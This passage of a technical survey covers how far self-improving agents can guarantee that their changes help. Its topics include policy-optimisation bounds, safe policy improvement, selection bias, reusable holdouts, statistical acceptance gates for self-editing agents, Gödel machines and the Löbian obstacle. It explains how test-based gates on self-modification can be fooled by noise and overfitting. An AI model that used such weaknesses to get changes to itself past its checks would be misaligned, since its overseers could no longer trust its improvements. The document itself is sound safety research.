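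Let D be the largest such distance in any state, and M the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. Let L be the gain that the agent would get if its changed policy still visited the old states. Then

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − 4γM D²/(1 − γ)².

Because the penalty depends on the square of the distance, it falls faster than the expected gain as the steps get smaller. With γ = 0.9 and M = 2, the penalty is 720 × D², so reducing the distance from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the penalty from 7.2 to 0.072. An agent that maximises the right-hand side in each round never gets worse, because it can always get zero by leaving its policy unchanged.

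This guarantee assumes the agent knows the advantages exactly. In practice, the agent has to use a limited number of trials to estimate L, which combines the advantages with the state frequencies. It also needs M and D, which are maxima over every state, including states that never occurred in the trials.

TRPO, the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues tested, departs from the theory in several ways. The penalty in the bound would have made its steps very small, so TRPO sets a fixed limit on the size of each step instead. Checking every state is impractical, so it limits the average difference between the policies over visited states. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for this, another measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It also uses sampled estimates of the advantages. In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, TRPO tended to improve steadily, but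 the theorem does not guarantee this for TRPO.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a guarantee for updates that limit only the average divergence, which bounds the possible loss but does not rule one out. If the KL limit is 0.01, γ = 0.9, and the new policy's average advantage in any state is at most 2 in size, the bound allows a loss of about 25. If values range from 0 to 10, no loss can exceed 10, so the bound does not exclude any possible loss in this case.

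### What practical algorithms do

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is simpler than TRPO and more widely used. It computes the ratio between the new and old probability of each action the agent tried. Once that ratio moves outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the rewarded direction, PPO removes the incentive to push it further, a step called clipping.

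*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examined the inner workings of both algorithms on simulated robots. On a walking task, the value networks were off by about 50 percent from the true values, even though they had low error on the targets the algorithm trained them to match. An evaluator can therefore do well on its training objective and still be a poor measure of value. The value networks were still useful, since agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward.

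The researchers also compared the direction of each update with a much better estimate based on ten million samples. With the usual 2,000 or so samples, the two directions were often only weakly correlated, and sometimes the correlation was zero or negative. Later in training, steps that raised the estimated objective often lowered the true reward. Using far more data largely fixed this for TRPO, but PPO consistently took steps that lowered the true reward even with the extra data. The agents still improved over training, so a sequence of updates can make progress even if not every update is an improvement.

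PPO's clipping does not enforce its own limit. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found that the largest ratios regularly exceeded the permitted range. Each round starts with the new and old policies identical, so all the ratios are 1 and the first step is unclipped. Nothing then forces the policy back if it overshoots. The average KL divergence stayed small, but how it changed during training depended on implementation details, such as how the code scales rewards and sets the learning rate. These details accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO and had a larger effect than the choice between the two algorithms.

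### Language models

Developers now use PPO and its variants to train language models, and several recent papers base new methods on the trust-region bound. In language model training, the action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the state is all the text so far. The reward usually comes at the end of the response, with no discounting (γ = 1). The original bound does not apply in this case because it divides by (1 − γ)², which is zero.

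In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derived a replacement that uses the response length, T, instead of the discount. If the reward's absolute value is at most 1, the penalty is 2T(T − 1)D², where D is again the largest total variation distance in any state. The penalty grows with the square of the length because a small change at an early token can affect everything that follows.

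This penalty can be very large for long responses. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate a penalty of 1,677 for a response of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. The reward itself cannot exceed 1. For the penalty to fall to 0.05, each token's distribution could shift by at most about 0.00004 in total variation distance.

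Li and colleagues prove tighter bounds, which reduce the figure to between 4.1 and 8.2, depending on what is known about the divergence. They describe these as the first non-vacuous guarantees for long responses, but in their numerical example, even a penalty of 4.1 is larger than any possible gain in reward. The 4.1 figure assumes, among other things, that the old and new distributions over whole responses differ by at most 0.05, which by itself prevents the expected reward from rising or falling by more than 0.05.

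Qi and colleagues also give a bound that uses the average change per token instead of the largest. It subtracts four times the expected sum of the changes over a response from the estimated gain. The estimated gain is at most twice that sum, so this bound can limit the size of a loss but cannot prove a gain.

Clipping also works poorly here because the ratio doesn't measure how much probability has moved. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1 percent of the probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19 percent, but the ratio is 0.81, which is within the usual range. Qi and colleagues replaced the ratio test with an estimate of the actual divergence. In their experiments on mathematics problems, training was more stable and final scores were higher than with a common variant of PPO.

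The software also introduces a mismatch. Training systems often use one program to generate responses and another to update the model, and small numerical differences between them can change the token probabilities even when the weights are identical. Li and colleagues discard any response in which a single token exceeds the divergence limit. This stabilised training in their experiments, but their guarantee requires the limit to hold in every situation the model could reach. Checking responses can reveal that this condition has failed, but discarding those that exceed the limit doesn't satisfy it.

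Other recent work uses the bound as justification without checking its size. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to motivate a family of training algorithms. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) argues that raising the estimated objective guarantees improvement as long as the policy does not change too much, but this is true only if the estimated gain is larger than the penalty. *SAT* (2026) applies the idea to several language models that take turns updating. Its penalty adds up the square roots of the models' divergence limits, so four models, each with a limit of 0.01, contribute a total of 0.4, compared with 0.1 for one model. Each of the four would need to take smaller steps to keep the same guarantee.

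### Improving a policy from logged data

The methods so far let an agent try out each new policy and collect more data. In medicine, for instance, this may be too risky, and the only data may be records of what happened under the old policy. Safe policy improvement uses these records to look for a better policy, and keeps the old one if the evidence is too weak.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, proceed as follows:

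1. Split the logged episodes into two sets.
2. Use one set to choose a candidate policy.
3. Use the other to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance.
4. Adopt the candidate only if this lower bound is above a required level, such as the old policy's performance.

The user chooses the required performance level and an acceptable probability of error, such as 5 percent. The method then has at most a 5 percent chance of adopting a policy below that level. It chooses a candidate policy using one part of the data and tests it on another, because a candidate chosen for its high score on some data tends to look better on those data than it really is.

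The method uses importance sampling to score a policy that nobody has run. It weights each logged episode by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions than the policy that generated the log. The weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely to take each of 20 logged actions, the episode's weight is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. If it is twice as likely to take each one, the weight is over a million. A few episodes can then dominate the estimate.

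The guarantee therefore requires a lot of data. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and we want a lower bound that is 0.05 below the estimate, with 95 percent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, requires about 600 episodes if they come from the candidate policy itself, and about 880,000 if they are logged episodes with weights of up to 38. Thomas and colleagues use a sharper inequality that copes better with rare large weights. They also offer statistical tests that need much less data, but the error probability of these tests is only approximately correct.

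The method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. If an action appears fewer than N times in a state, the new policy takes it there with the same probability as the old one did. The method then optimises the remaining choices, using a model of the environment estimated from the data.

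In the two-state problem, suppose the log contains thousands of steps in which the agent stayed in A and three in which it moved to B. With N = 50, the new policy would move to B as rarely as the old one did, whatever the estimated value of B, so it would not make the mistaken switch that cut the value of A to 4.5.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true loss is no larger than an error term minus the gain that the estimated model predicts. For a problem with S states, K actions and a largest possible value of V_max, the error term is

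(4V_max/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SK × 2^S/δ)).

The new policy is therefore guaranteed to be an improvement at the chosen confidence level only if its predicted gain is larger than this term. For the two-state problem, with two actions, γ = 0.9, V_max = 10 and 95 percent confidence, reducing the term to 1 takes about 2.1 million observations of each action that the new policy may change. Halving the term would take four times as many. The proof covers every problem of this size, including very noisy ones, so real problems may need far fewer. In their experiments, Laroche and colleagues treat N as a setting to tune and use much smaller values, for which the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

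Under either method, the agent cannot adopt behaviour that the old policy never tried. If an agent has always stayed in A, importance sampling has no episodes from which to estimate the value of moving to B, and the rule of Laroche and colleagues keeps the probability of moving at zero. This protects the agent if the reward in B is 0.5. But if the reward is 2, the agent stays at a value of 10 when it could reach 18, and more data from the same policy will not change that.

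## Choosing the best-scoring change: selection bias and statistical tests

A system that tests many candidate changes and keeps the one with the highest score will usually overestimate that change's benefit, even if its evaluator is right on average. Suppose none of 20 candidates affects the true score, and the evaluator's measurement of each has random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest-scoring candidate will appear about 3.7 points better than the current system, only because its measurement had the largest positive error.

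The illusory gain grows with the number of candidates:

| Candidates tested | Average apparent gain of the winner (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 |

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis. The winner's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. If the evaluator is unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the winner's average error is zero or positive. It is positive whenever a worse option has some chance of winning.

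Picking the best-scoring candidate can still be worthwhile if the candidates really differ. Suppose their true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise is still 2 points. On average, the winner among 20 candidates then appears about 4.2 points better than the current system but is really about 0.8 points better, and it has a nearly one-in-five chance of being worse. But if the typical candidate makes the system worse, selection may not make up for it. If the average effect is −1 point, the winner still appears 3.2 points better on average but is really about 0.2 points worse.

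Smith and Winkler's remedy uses Bayes' rule to move each estimate towards the average value of such options. In this example the true effects have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 4, so on average only a fifth of a candidate's apparent difference from the average is real. The correction turns 4.2 into 0.8 in the first case and 3.2 into −0.2 in the second, where the gate would now reject the winner. To apply this correction, the system has to know how much its candidates usually help or harm.

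### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, makes this kind of selection at every step. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward R and arriving in state s′, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

R + γ × (the highest estimated Q-value in s′).

Suppose s′ has 20 actions that are all worth 0, and the estimates have a noise of 2 points. The highest estimate then averages 3.7. With γ = 0.9, going to s′ appears to be worth about 3.4, so the agent would typically give up a guaranteed reward of 3 to get there. The error also spreads to states that lead to s, because their values depend on the inflated estimate.

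In *Double Q-learning*, Hado van Hasselt (2010) demonstrated the problem using simulated roulette, where a player can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away. Each bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, one version of Q-learning still valued every bet at more than 20 dollars.

Van Hasselt's remedy is to learn two sets of estimates from different experience, then use one to choose the best action and the other to value it. Since the noise that made an action win in the first set is absent from the second, the 20 worthless actions now get an average value of 0. The method can instead underestimate the best action's value. If one action is worth 1 and another 0, and the first set picks the wrong one 30 percent of the time, the average value is 0.7 instead of 1.

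A gate can apply the same remedy by choosing a candidate on one set of tests and confirming it on another. With a noise of 2 points, a single useless candidate has a 5 percent chance of showing a gain above 3.3 points. If a gate applies that threshold to the best of 20 useless candidates, it will accept one 64 percent of the time. Retesting the winner on fresh tasks, or raising the threshold to 5.6 points, brings this back to 5 percent.

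Under the second option, generating more candidates can reduce the guaranteed chance of adopting a good one. Cai and colleagues show that a larger pool is more likely to contain a real improvement, but the error ranges must also widen to cover every candidate.

### Reusing a test set

Confirming a winner on separate tests works as long as those tests have not influenced the candidates. This condition fails if the system reuses the tests in the next round, because the current version was selected partly because of its luck on them. Suppose each edit leaves the true score unchanged but shifts the score on these tests by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the system keeps every edit that raises the test score, that score rises by about 0.2 points per round. After 50 rounds, it has risen by about 10 points without any improvement in the system.

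The 2e inequality doesn't prevent this, because e has to cover every version the process might produce. A test set of 1,000 questions measures most systems to within about 3 points, but a system that has memorised the answers scores 100 percent on it even if it does badly elsewhere.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, proposed a way to make one test set last longer. The system works freely with its training data but can consult the held-out data only through a procedure that does the following for each query:

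1. It computes the score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training score, which the system already knew.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If a version scores 80 on the training data and 79 on the held-out data, the system learns only that the two scores are close. If the scores are 80 and 71, it receives a noisy figure near 71 and can tell that it has overfitted. The procedure also adds random noise when it compares the gap between the scores with a threshold, so the system can't work out the held-out score by probing. The number of overfitted versions that the procedure can detect grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out examples.

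Dwork and colleagues tested this on artificial data with random labels, where no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50 percent. When an analyst used an ordinary held-out set to choose among thousands of variables, the resulting classifier scored over 60 percent on that set. With the reusable version, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50 percent.

### Error budgets and the Statistical Gödel Machine

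Even with fresh data in every round, mistakes accumulate. If each of 50 rounds tests a useless change and has a 5 percent chance of accepting it, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 92 percent. An error budget fixes the total risk for the run and divides it among the rounds. Splitting 5 percent equally over 50 rounds leaves 0.1 percent for each. With a noise of 2 points, this raises the required gain from 3.3 points to 6.2.

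If the number of rounds has no fixed limit, the shares have to shrink. For example, round k can get 1/(k(k + 1)) of the budget, because these fractions never add up to more than 1. The required gain is then 3.9 points in round 1, 6.6 in round 10 and 8.8 in round 100. The system can lower these thresholds by testing more, but halving the noise takes four times as many tests.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) bases an acceptance rule on such a budget. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires formal proofs, which are hard to obtain for a learning system that can be evaluated only through noisy tests, so the statistical version requires a certificate of improvement instead. It separates the search for changes from the tests that confirm them, and accepts a change only if the evidence meets the limit set by the budget for the whole run.

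The certificate applies only to a specified evaluation objective, which may omit tasks that a change breaks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weaker than a proof. Their numerical and synthetic experiments measure the trade-off among accepting bad changes, missing good ones and running more tests.

### Gains on failed tasks and losses on solved ones

Because an edit that repairs failed tasks can break solved ones, the acceptance rule that Cai and colleagues propose measures the two effects separately.

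Let Z be the current agent's failure rate. Let L be the average gain in expected reward on failed tasks, multiplied by Z to give its contribution to J. Let D be the average size of the change in expected reward on solved tasks, counting gains and losses alike. In the worst case, every change on the solved tasks is a loss, so

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − (1 − Z)D.

Suppose the agent fails 40 percent of its tasks, and an edit raises the expected reward on those tasks by 0.2 on average, so L = 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If the rule permits an average change of up to 0.05 in either direction on solved tasks, the guaranteed gain is 0.08 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.05. Out of 100 tasks, the agent on average solves eight more of the 40 it used to fail and loses at most three of the other 60. If the expected reward on solved tasks instead rose by 0.05 on average, J would rise by 0.11.

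An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a task can belong partly to the solved group and partly to the failed group. A task that the agent fails 30 percent of the time counts as 30 percent failed and 70 percent solved.

In practice, the agent has only estimates of L, D and Z. The *two-gate rule* sets a minimum τ for the estimate of L and a maximum δ for the estimate of D. It also requires the guaranteed gain to remain positive after allowing for estimation error:

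τ − e_L − (1 − Z + e_Z)(δ + e_D) > 0,

where Z is now the estimated failure rate, and e_L, e_D and e_Z are the largest errors expected in the three estimates. With τ = 0.08, δ = 0.05, e_L = 0.015, e_D = 0.025 and e_Z = 0.005, the guaranteed gain falls from 0.05 to about 0.02.

Achieving errors this small takes a lot of testing, mainly because random variation between runs can look like a real change. If an agent solves a task half the time, two identical copies run once each will get different results half the time, so D appears to be 0.5 when it is really 0. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this bias, but getting it down to 0.01 can take 5,000 runs of each agent on every task.

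Cai and colleagues illustrate their bounds with 1,000 failed tasks, 2,000 reference tasks and 20,000 runs of each agent per task. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.4, this comes to about 88 million runs. By their formulas, the rule could then accept an edit only if its estimated contribution on failed tasks were at least 0.23, so it would reject the edit in the example, whose estimate was 0.08.

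If only the overall score matters, comparing the two agents directly takes much less testing. With about 2,400 fresh tasks and one run of each agent per task, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 percent confidence lower bound on the true gain that is 0.05 below the measured gain. The two-gate rule needs more testing, but it also limits how much the agent's performance changes on tasks it already solves.

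### The guarantee for one step and for a sequence

Cai and colleagues prove that, in a single round, the probability of adopting a change whose true gain is below the guaranteed amount is at most a chosen limit, such as 5 percent. This limit covers all rounds, including those in which the rule adopts nothing. If the rule adopts a change in only one round out of ten, half of the adopted changes could fall short of the guaranteed amount and the 5 percent limit would still hold.

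Over several rounds, the error limits for the individual rounds must add up to no more than the error limit for the whole run. With 20 rounds at 0.25 percent each, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every adopted change delivers its guaranteed gain. If they all do, three changes with guaranteed gains of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 raise J by at least 0.10 in total. The rounds don't have to be independent, so later changes may build on earlier ones.

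The evaluation data must still be separate from the failures that prompted the edit, and the agent must finalize its candidate before the evaluation begins. Each time it adopts a candidate, it must also collect new reference data, because the old records, which show the tasks the previous agent failed, helped to select the new one.

The guarantee also assumes that users keep bringing the same mix of tasks. If the mix changes, Cai and colleagues subtract each round's total variation distance between the old and new mixes from the guaranteed gain. A shift of 0.01 per round adds up to 0.20 over 20 rounds, which is more than the example's guaranteed gain of 0.10.

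### Where the rule stops accepting changes

As an agent improves, it has fewer failures left to repair and more solved tasks to put at risk. Suppose it solves 96 tasks out of 100 and the permitted change is 0.05. Repairing all four failures would gain 4 tasks, but the rule allows for a loss of 0.05 × 96 = 4.8 tasks, so it can't accept any edit, even a perfect one. In general, the rule can validate further improvement only while

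J < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − e,

where e combines several estimation errors. If every failure earns 0, every success earns 1 and there is no estimation error, the ceiling for δ = 0.05 is about 95.2 percent. An error of e = 0.05 lowers it to about 90.5 percent.

This ceiling exists because the rule assumes that every edit causes the largest permitted loss. Cai and colleagues therefore propose an alternative rule that subtracts the losses measured for each edit, plus a margin for error. This rule can accept an edit that repairs two of the four failures and breaks nothing, provided the measurements are precise enough.

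Precise validation takes more runs as the gap to a perfect score narrows. In Cai and colleagues' example, halving the gap requires up to about four times as many tasks and four times as many runs per task, or 16 times as many runs in total. They also prove a minimum number of runs for any validation method. In the worst case, the expected number of runs must at least double when the gap halves. The minimum is only 40 runs for a failure rate of 0.4 and a gap of 0.001.

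Progress can stop well below the ceiling if the gate requires more evidence than the tests provide. In the data-science experiment, only two of 288 attempted edits passed the gate, but based on later tests, an estimated 26 to 39 percent of the edits from each of three generation methods met the target. These estimates are rough, with error ranges as wide as 14 to 65 percent. The target was also loose because it allowed an average change of 0.50 on solved tasks. Meeting it would guarantee an overall gain only for an agent that failed more than 90 percent of its tasks.

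The proposer can also run out of good ideas, even after a validated first step. Cai and colleagues prove this with their four-task example, in which only one of two versions of the agent stalls after its first success. Both versions propose the same second edit. They differ only in how the code produced by that edit behaves, and no first-round candidate contains that code.

The proof holds for any number of candidates per round. It allows any relationship between an agent's code and its behaviour, so it doesn't show that real agents tend to stall after one success. Guaranteeing later progress would require another assumption about how the effects of later edits relate to what the first round revealed.

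### Everything the system could become

To reuse one test set safely throughout a run, a system needs an error bound that covers every version it could become. Wang and colleagues identify when such a bound is possible for systems that learn to classify examples. The condition concerns capacity, measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a set of classifiers can label in every possible yes/no combination.

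In one of their examples, a learner classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so it can fit any labels on d + 1 different numbers. At degree 19, the learner can fit 20 randomly labelled examples perfectly, but this doesn't show how well it will classify new ones. If it raises the degree whenever that improves the fit to its existing data, every change looks like progress, and its capacity to fit arbitrary labels can keep growing. Changing the training algorithm at a fixed degree doesn't increase this capacity, because the set of available classifiers stays the same.

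Learning is guaranteed if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to get that close to the best available classifier, whatever the source of the data. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all classifiers it could reach has a finite VC dimension.

Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. A finished, deterministic program can label a set of examples in only one way, so its VC dimension is 0, but a process that can reach any program can produce every possible labelling.

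Wang and colleagues therefore propose a gate that accepts a new version only if it achieves a minimum gain on validation data and belongs to a fixed, limited-capacity set of classifiers. With high probability, the validation scores of all classifiers in that set are simultaneously close to their true scores, so the system can reuse the validation data for any number of rounds without dividing an error budget among them. The system must choose the set and the thresholds before it sees those data. If it tunes them on the data, it needs fresh data or a reusable holdout. The gate must also stay in place.

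A learner without a capacity limit may still do well. Wang and colleagues note that large neural networks often perform far better on new data than worst-case bounds predict. Their proof that self-modification will destroy the guarantee assumes a learner that can always add capacity and gets a higher internal score for doing so. Limiting capacity doesn't protect a learner from every harmful change. A learner that cuts its memory to a fixed number of states can lose the ability to learn a simple rule such as "yes for every whole number from k upwards", which has a VC dimension of 1.

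For agents that edit text or code, we can estimate how many test tasks are needed by counting the possible versions. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring one fixed agent's success rate to within 2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes about 4,600 tasks. If the agent may replace 125 characters of its code with any others, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and measuring all of them with the same accuracy and overall confidence takes about 870,000 tasks.

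Far fewer tasks are needed if the system learns little from the test. Suppose a gate reports only "accept" or "reject", and nothing else about the test tasks influences the proposals. After 50 rounds there are at most 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of answers, so the process could have tested at most about 2⁵⁰ versions. About 48,000 tasks are enough to cover them all, however long the edits are. If the system also sees which tasks it failed, the number of possible versions grows much faster and this bound no longer applies.

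## Accepting only proven improvements, and what no automatic test can decide

A gate that relies on tests always leaves some risk of accepting a harmful change, and reducing that risk takes more test tasks. A gate that accepts only proven improvements has no sampling error. If the assumptions behind a proof are true, its conclusion is too, and trying more candidates doesn't make a false conclusion easier to prove.

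### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the environment and can be any existing method, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm. The other looks for a proof that some rewrite of the machine's software would be beneficial. A rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

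The proofs start from axioms stored in the machine, which describe:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
- which rewards the machine receives, and what its actions and computing time cost
- what the designers know or assume about the environment
- the contents of the memory at the start, including the machine's own program
- the utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life
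- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and text manipulation

The machine can also read part of its memory and add what it finds as a theorem, so its proofs can draw on what it has observed.

The proof searcher tests short programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier theorems, so they can't insert an invalid step. Each program has a prior probability P, which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i of the search, every program with P of at least 2⁻ⁱ runs for up to 2ⁱ × P steps. Each new phase therefore doubles the time limits and includes longer programs.

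Suppose the programming language has 16 instructions, all equally likely. A program of 10 instructions has P = 16⁻¹⁰, or about one in a trillion. If it needs 1,000 steps to write a useful proof, the search takes around 10¹⁵ steps, or a few weeks at a billion steps per second. Each extra instruction multiplies the time by 16, so a program of 12 instructions would take a decade or more.

Schmidhuber proves that this search is optimal up to a constant factor, meaning that as the theorems get harder, its running time grows no faster than that of the best proof-writing program. But the constant is 1/P, which is about a trillion in this example. He argues that a Gödel machine can reduce such factors by rewriting its own proof searcher, if it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile.

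### When the machine rewrites itself

The machine executes a rewrite only after proving that

expected utility of switching now > expected utility of continuing with the current software.

If the machine keeps its current software, it also keeps searching for rewrites. It therefore has to compare the proposed rewrite with everything its unchanged software might find later.

For example, suppose the machine would earn a total of 100 if it never changed again, but its proof searcher would later find a rewrite that raises the total to 110. A rewrite available now would bring the total to 105 but delete the proof searcher. The machine cannot prove that this rewrite is better than continuing to search, which is worth 110, so it keeps searching. If the rewrite had the same immediate benefit but kept the proof searcher, it might be worth 112, and the machine could accept it. Policy iteration, by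 contrast, compares a change with an old policy that stays the same forever.

According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, executing an accepted rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative. He calls the rewrite "globally optimal" in this sense. The proof is short because the condition the machine has to prove already contains this comparison. The optimality is also relative to the initial proof searcher. A much better rewrite may exist, but it doesn't affect the comparison if the searcher would never find it.

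Because the utility function covers the rest of the machine's life, a proof that a rewrite is beneficial also accounts for the later self-modifications that the rewrite leads to. If a rewrite gave a quick gain but caused destructive changes afterwards, those losses would count against it. The proof concerns expected utility, so an accepted rewrite can still turn out badly through bad luck. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the machine will find another improvement, or that improvements will come faster.

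Some of these proofs may be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install, the machine may be able to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating either expected utility. Schmidhuber also expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close, can prove that it should set off now and work out the details of the route later.

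### What the proof guarantees

The global optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they can be consistent and still be false. In the two-state problem, an axiom that overstates the reward in B could let the machine validly prove that moving to B is an improvement, even though the move cuts the value of A from 10 to 4.5.

Hardware can also fail. Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should allow for this by treating its theorems as true only with some probability.

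The utility function must also be right. The machine can change it only after proving that the change is beneficial according to the current one, so it can't adopt a function that gives huge rewards for nothing. But the same rule also keeps a badly chosen utility function in place, such as one that rewards a chess program for taking pieces rather than winning.

Even with true axioms and the right utility function, a Gödel machine will miss some improvements. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system of the usual kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove, and that in some specially constructed environments it could never prove that any rewrite is worthwhile. He replies that people can't do much either if no proof exists, but this is too strong, because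 engineers often keep a change based on test results alone. A Gödel machine can use test results too, but only if its axioms describe how those results relate to future performance.

No one has built a full Gödel machine. It would need a formal description of its own hardware and software, and assumptions about its environment that are true and useful. It would then have to prove how rewriting a large program affects the rewards it receives over its lifetime. Schmidhuber's paper leaves open the practical question of which theorems designers should add as axioms so that the machine does not have to prove them. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the name but replaces the proofs with benchmark tests.

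### The Löbian obstacle

A system that acts only on proofs has particular difficulty approving a successor that works the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

Suppose the can-collecting robot must never let its battery run flat. It takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It now considers replacing itself with a version that finds proofs faster but uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. It can't predict everything the new version will do, but it knows that the new version will act only when T proves the action is safe. To approve the replacement, the robot must also establish that any action T proves safe really is safe.

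Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, blocks this step. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T already proves φ. A consistent system can't prove every statement, so T, if consistent, can't prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for every φ. The robot can prove that its successor would be right to call a particular action safe only if the robot can already prove that the action is safe.

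The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The extended system can then prove that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T creates no contradiction. The extended system has therefore proved its own consistency.
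4. By Gödel's theorem, the extended system must be inconsistent.
5. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

If the robot checked every proof itself before its successor acted, the successor could do only what the robot had approved, and there would be little point in building it. A person who believes the axioms of T can avoid this difficulty by reasoning outside T and concluding that what T proves is true.

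A Gödel machine may face the same problem when it considers a new proof searcher. If the new searcher produces the same proofs in less time, the machine might be able to justify it without a general principle of trust. A searcher that would choose different rewrites is harder to justify, because its benefit depends on decisions it will base on proofs nobody has found yet.

### Ways round the obstacle

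One solution is to let each successor use a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be a starting system T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five replacements the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way. A stronger starting system allows more replacements, but each new version can still prove fewer statements than the one before, even if it is faster.

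Other researchers look for agents that can approve successors like themselves without losing strength. They call such designs "tiling" because they repeat from one version to the next, like floor tiles. Earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein found tiling designs for some agents that act on proofs, provided the agents can prove certain basic properties of their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on this by showing that causal graphs, which are diagrams of which events influence which others, are a suitable environment if they have a particular structure. An agent in a less orderly environment might be unable to prove the required properties.

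Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also require that the agent not have to predict exactly what its successor will do. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't predict in detail what a mind more intelligent than their own would do. Vingean reflection is a condition that a solution should meet, but it doesn't remove the obstacle. An agent that reasons about its successor only in general terms can't check each of the successor's actions, so it has to justify trusting its reasoning as a whole.

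An agent can also stop requiring certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes one way to reason like this. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. Suppose it currently assigns a statement a low probability. If we condition on it later assigning that statement a probability above 95 percent, its current probability for the statement rises to at least 95 percent. Roughly speaking, it treats its later revisions as justified.

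This trust must allow for statements that refer to the inductor's future beliefs, such as "my future self will assign this statement a probability below 50 percent". If the future probability is exactly 50 percent, the statement is false, so the inductor should give it a very low probability. Given only that the future probability will be extremely close to 50 percent, the inductor assigns the statement about 50 percent. The self-trust result in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) therefore gives the inductor access to its future beliefs only with limited precision.

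Logical induction replaces proof with probability. Its guarantees apply only after a long enough computation, so they don't certify any particular early decision. A gate that accepted a change because the inductor assigned it a 95 percent probability of helping could still accept a harmful one.

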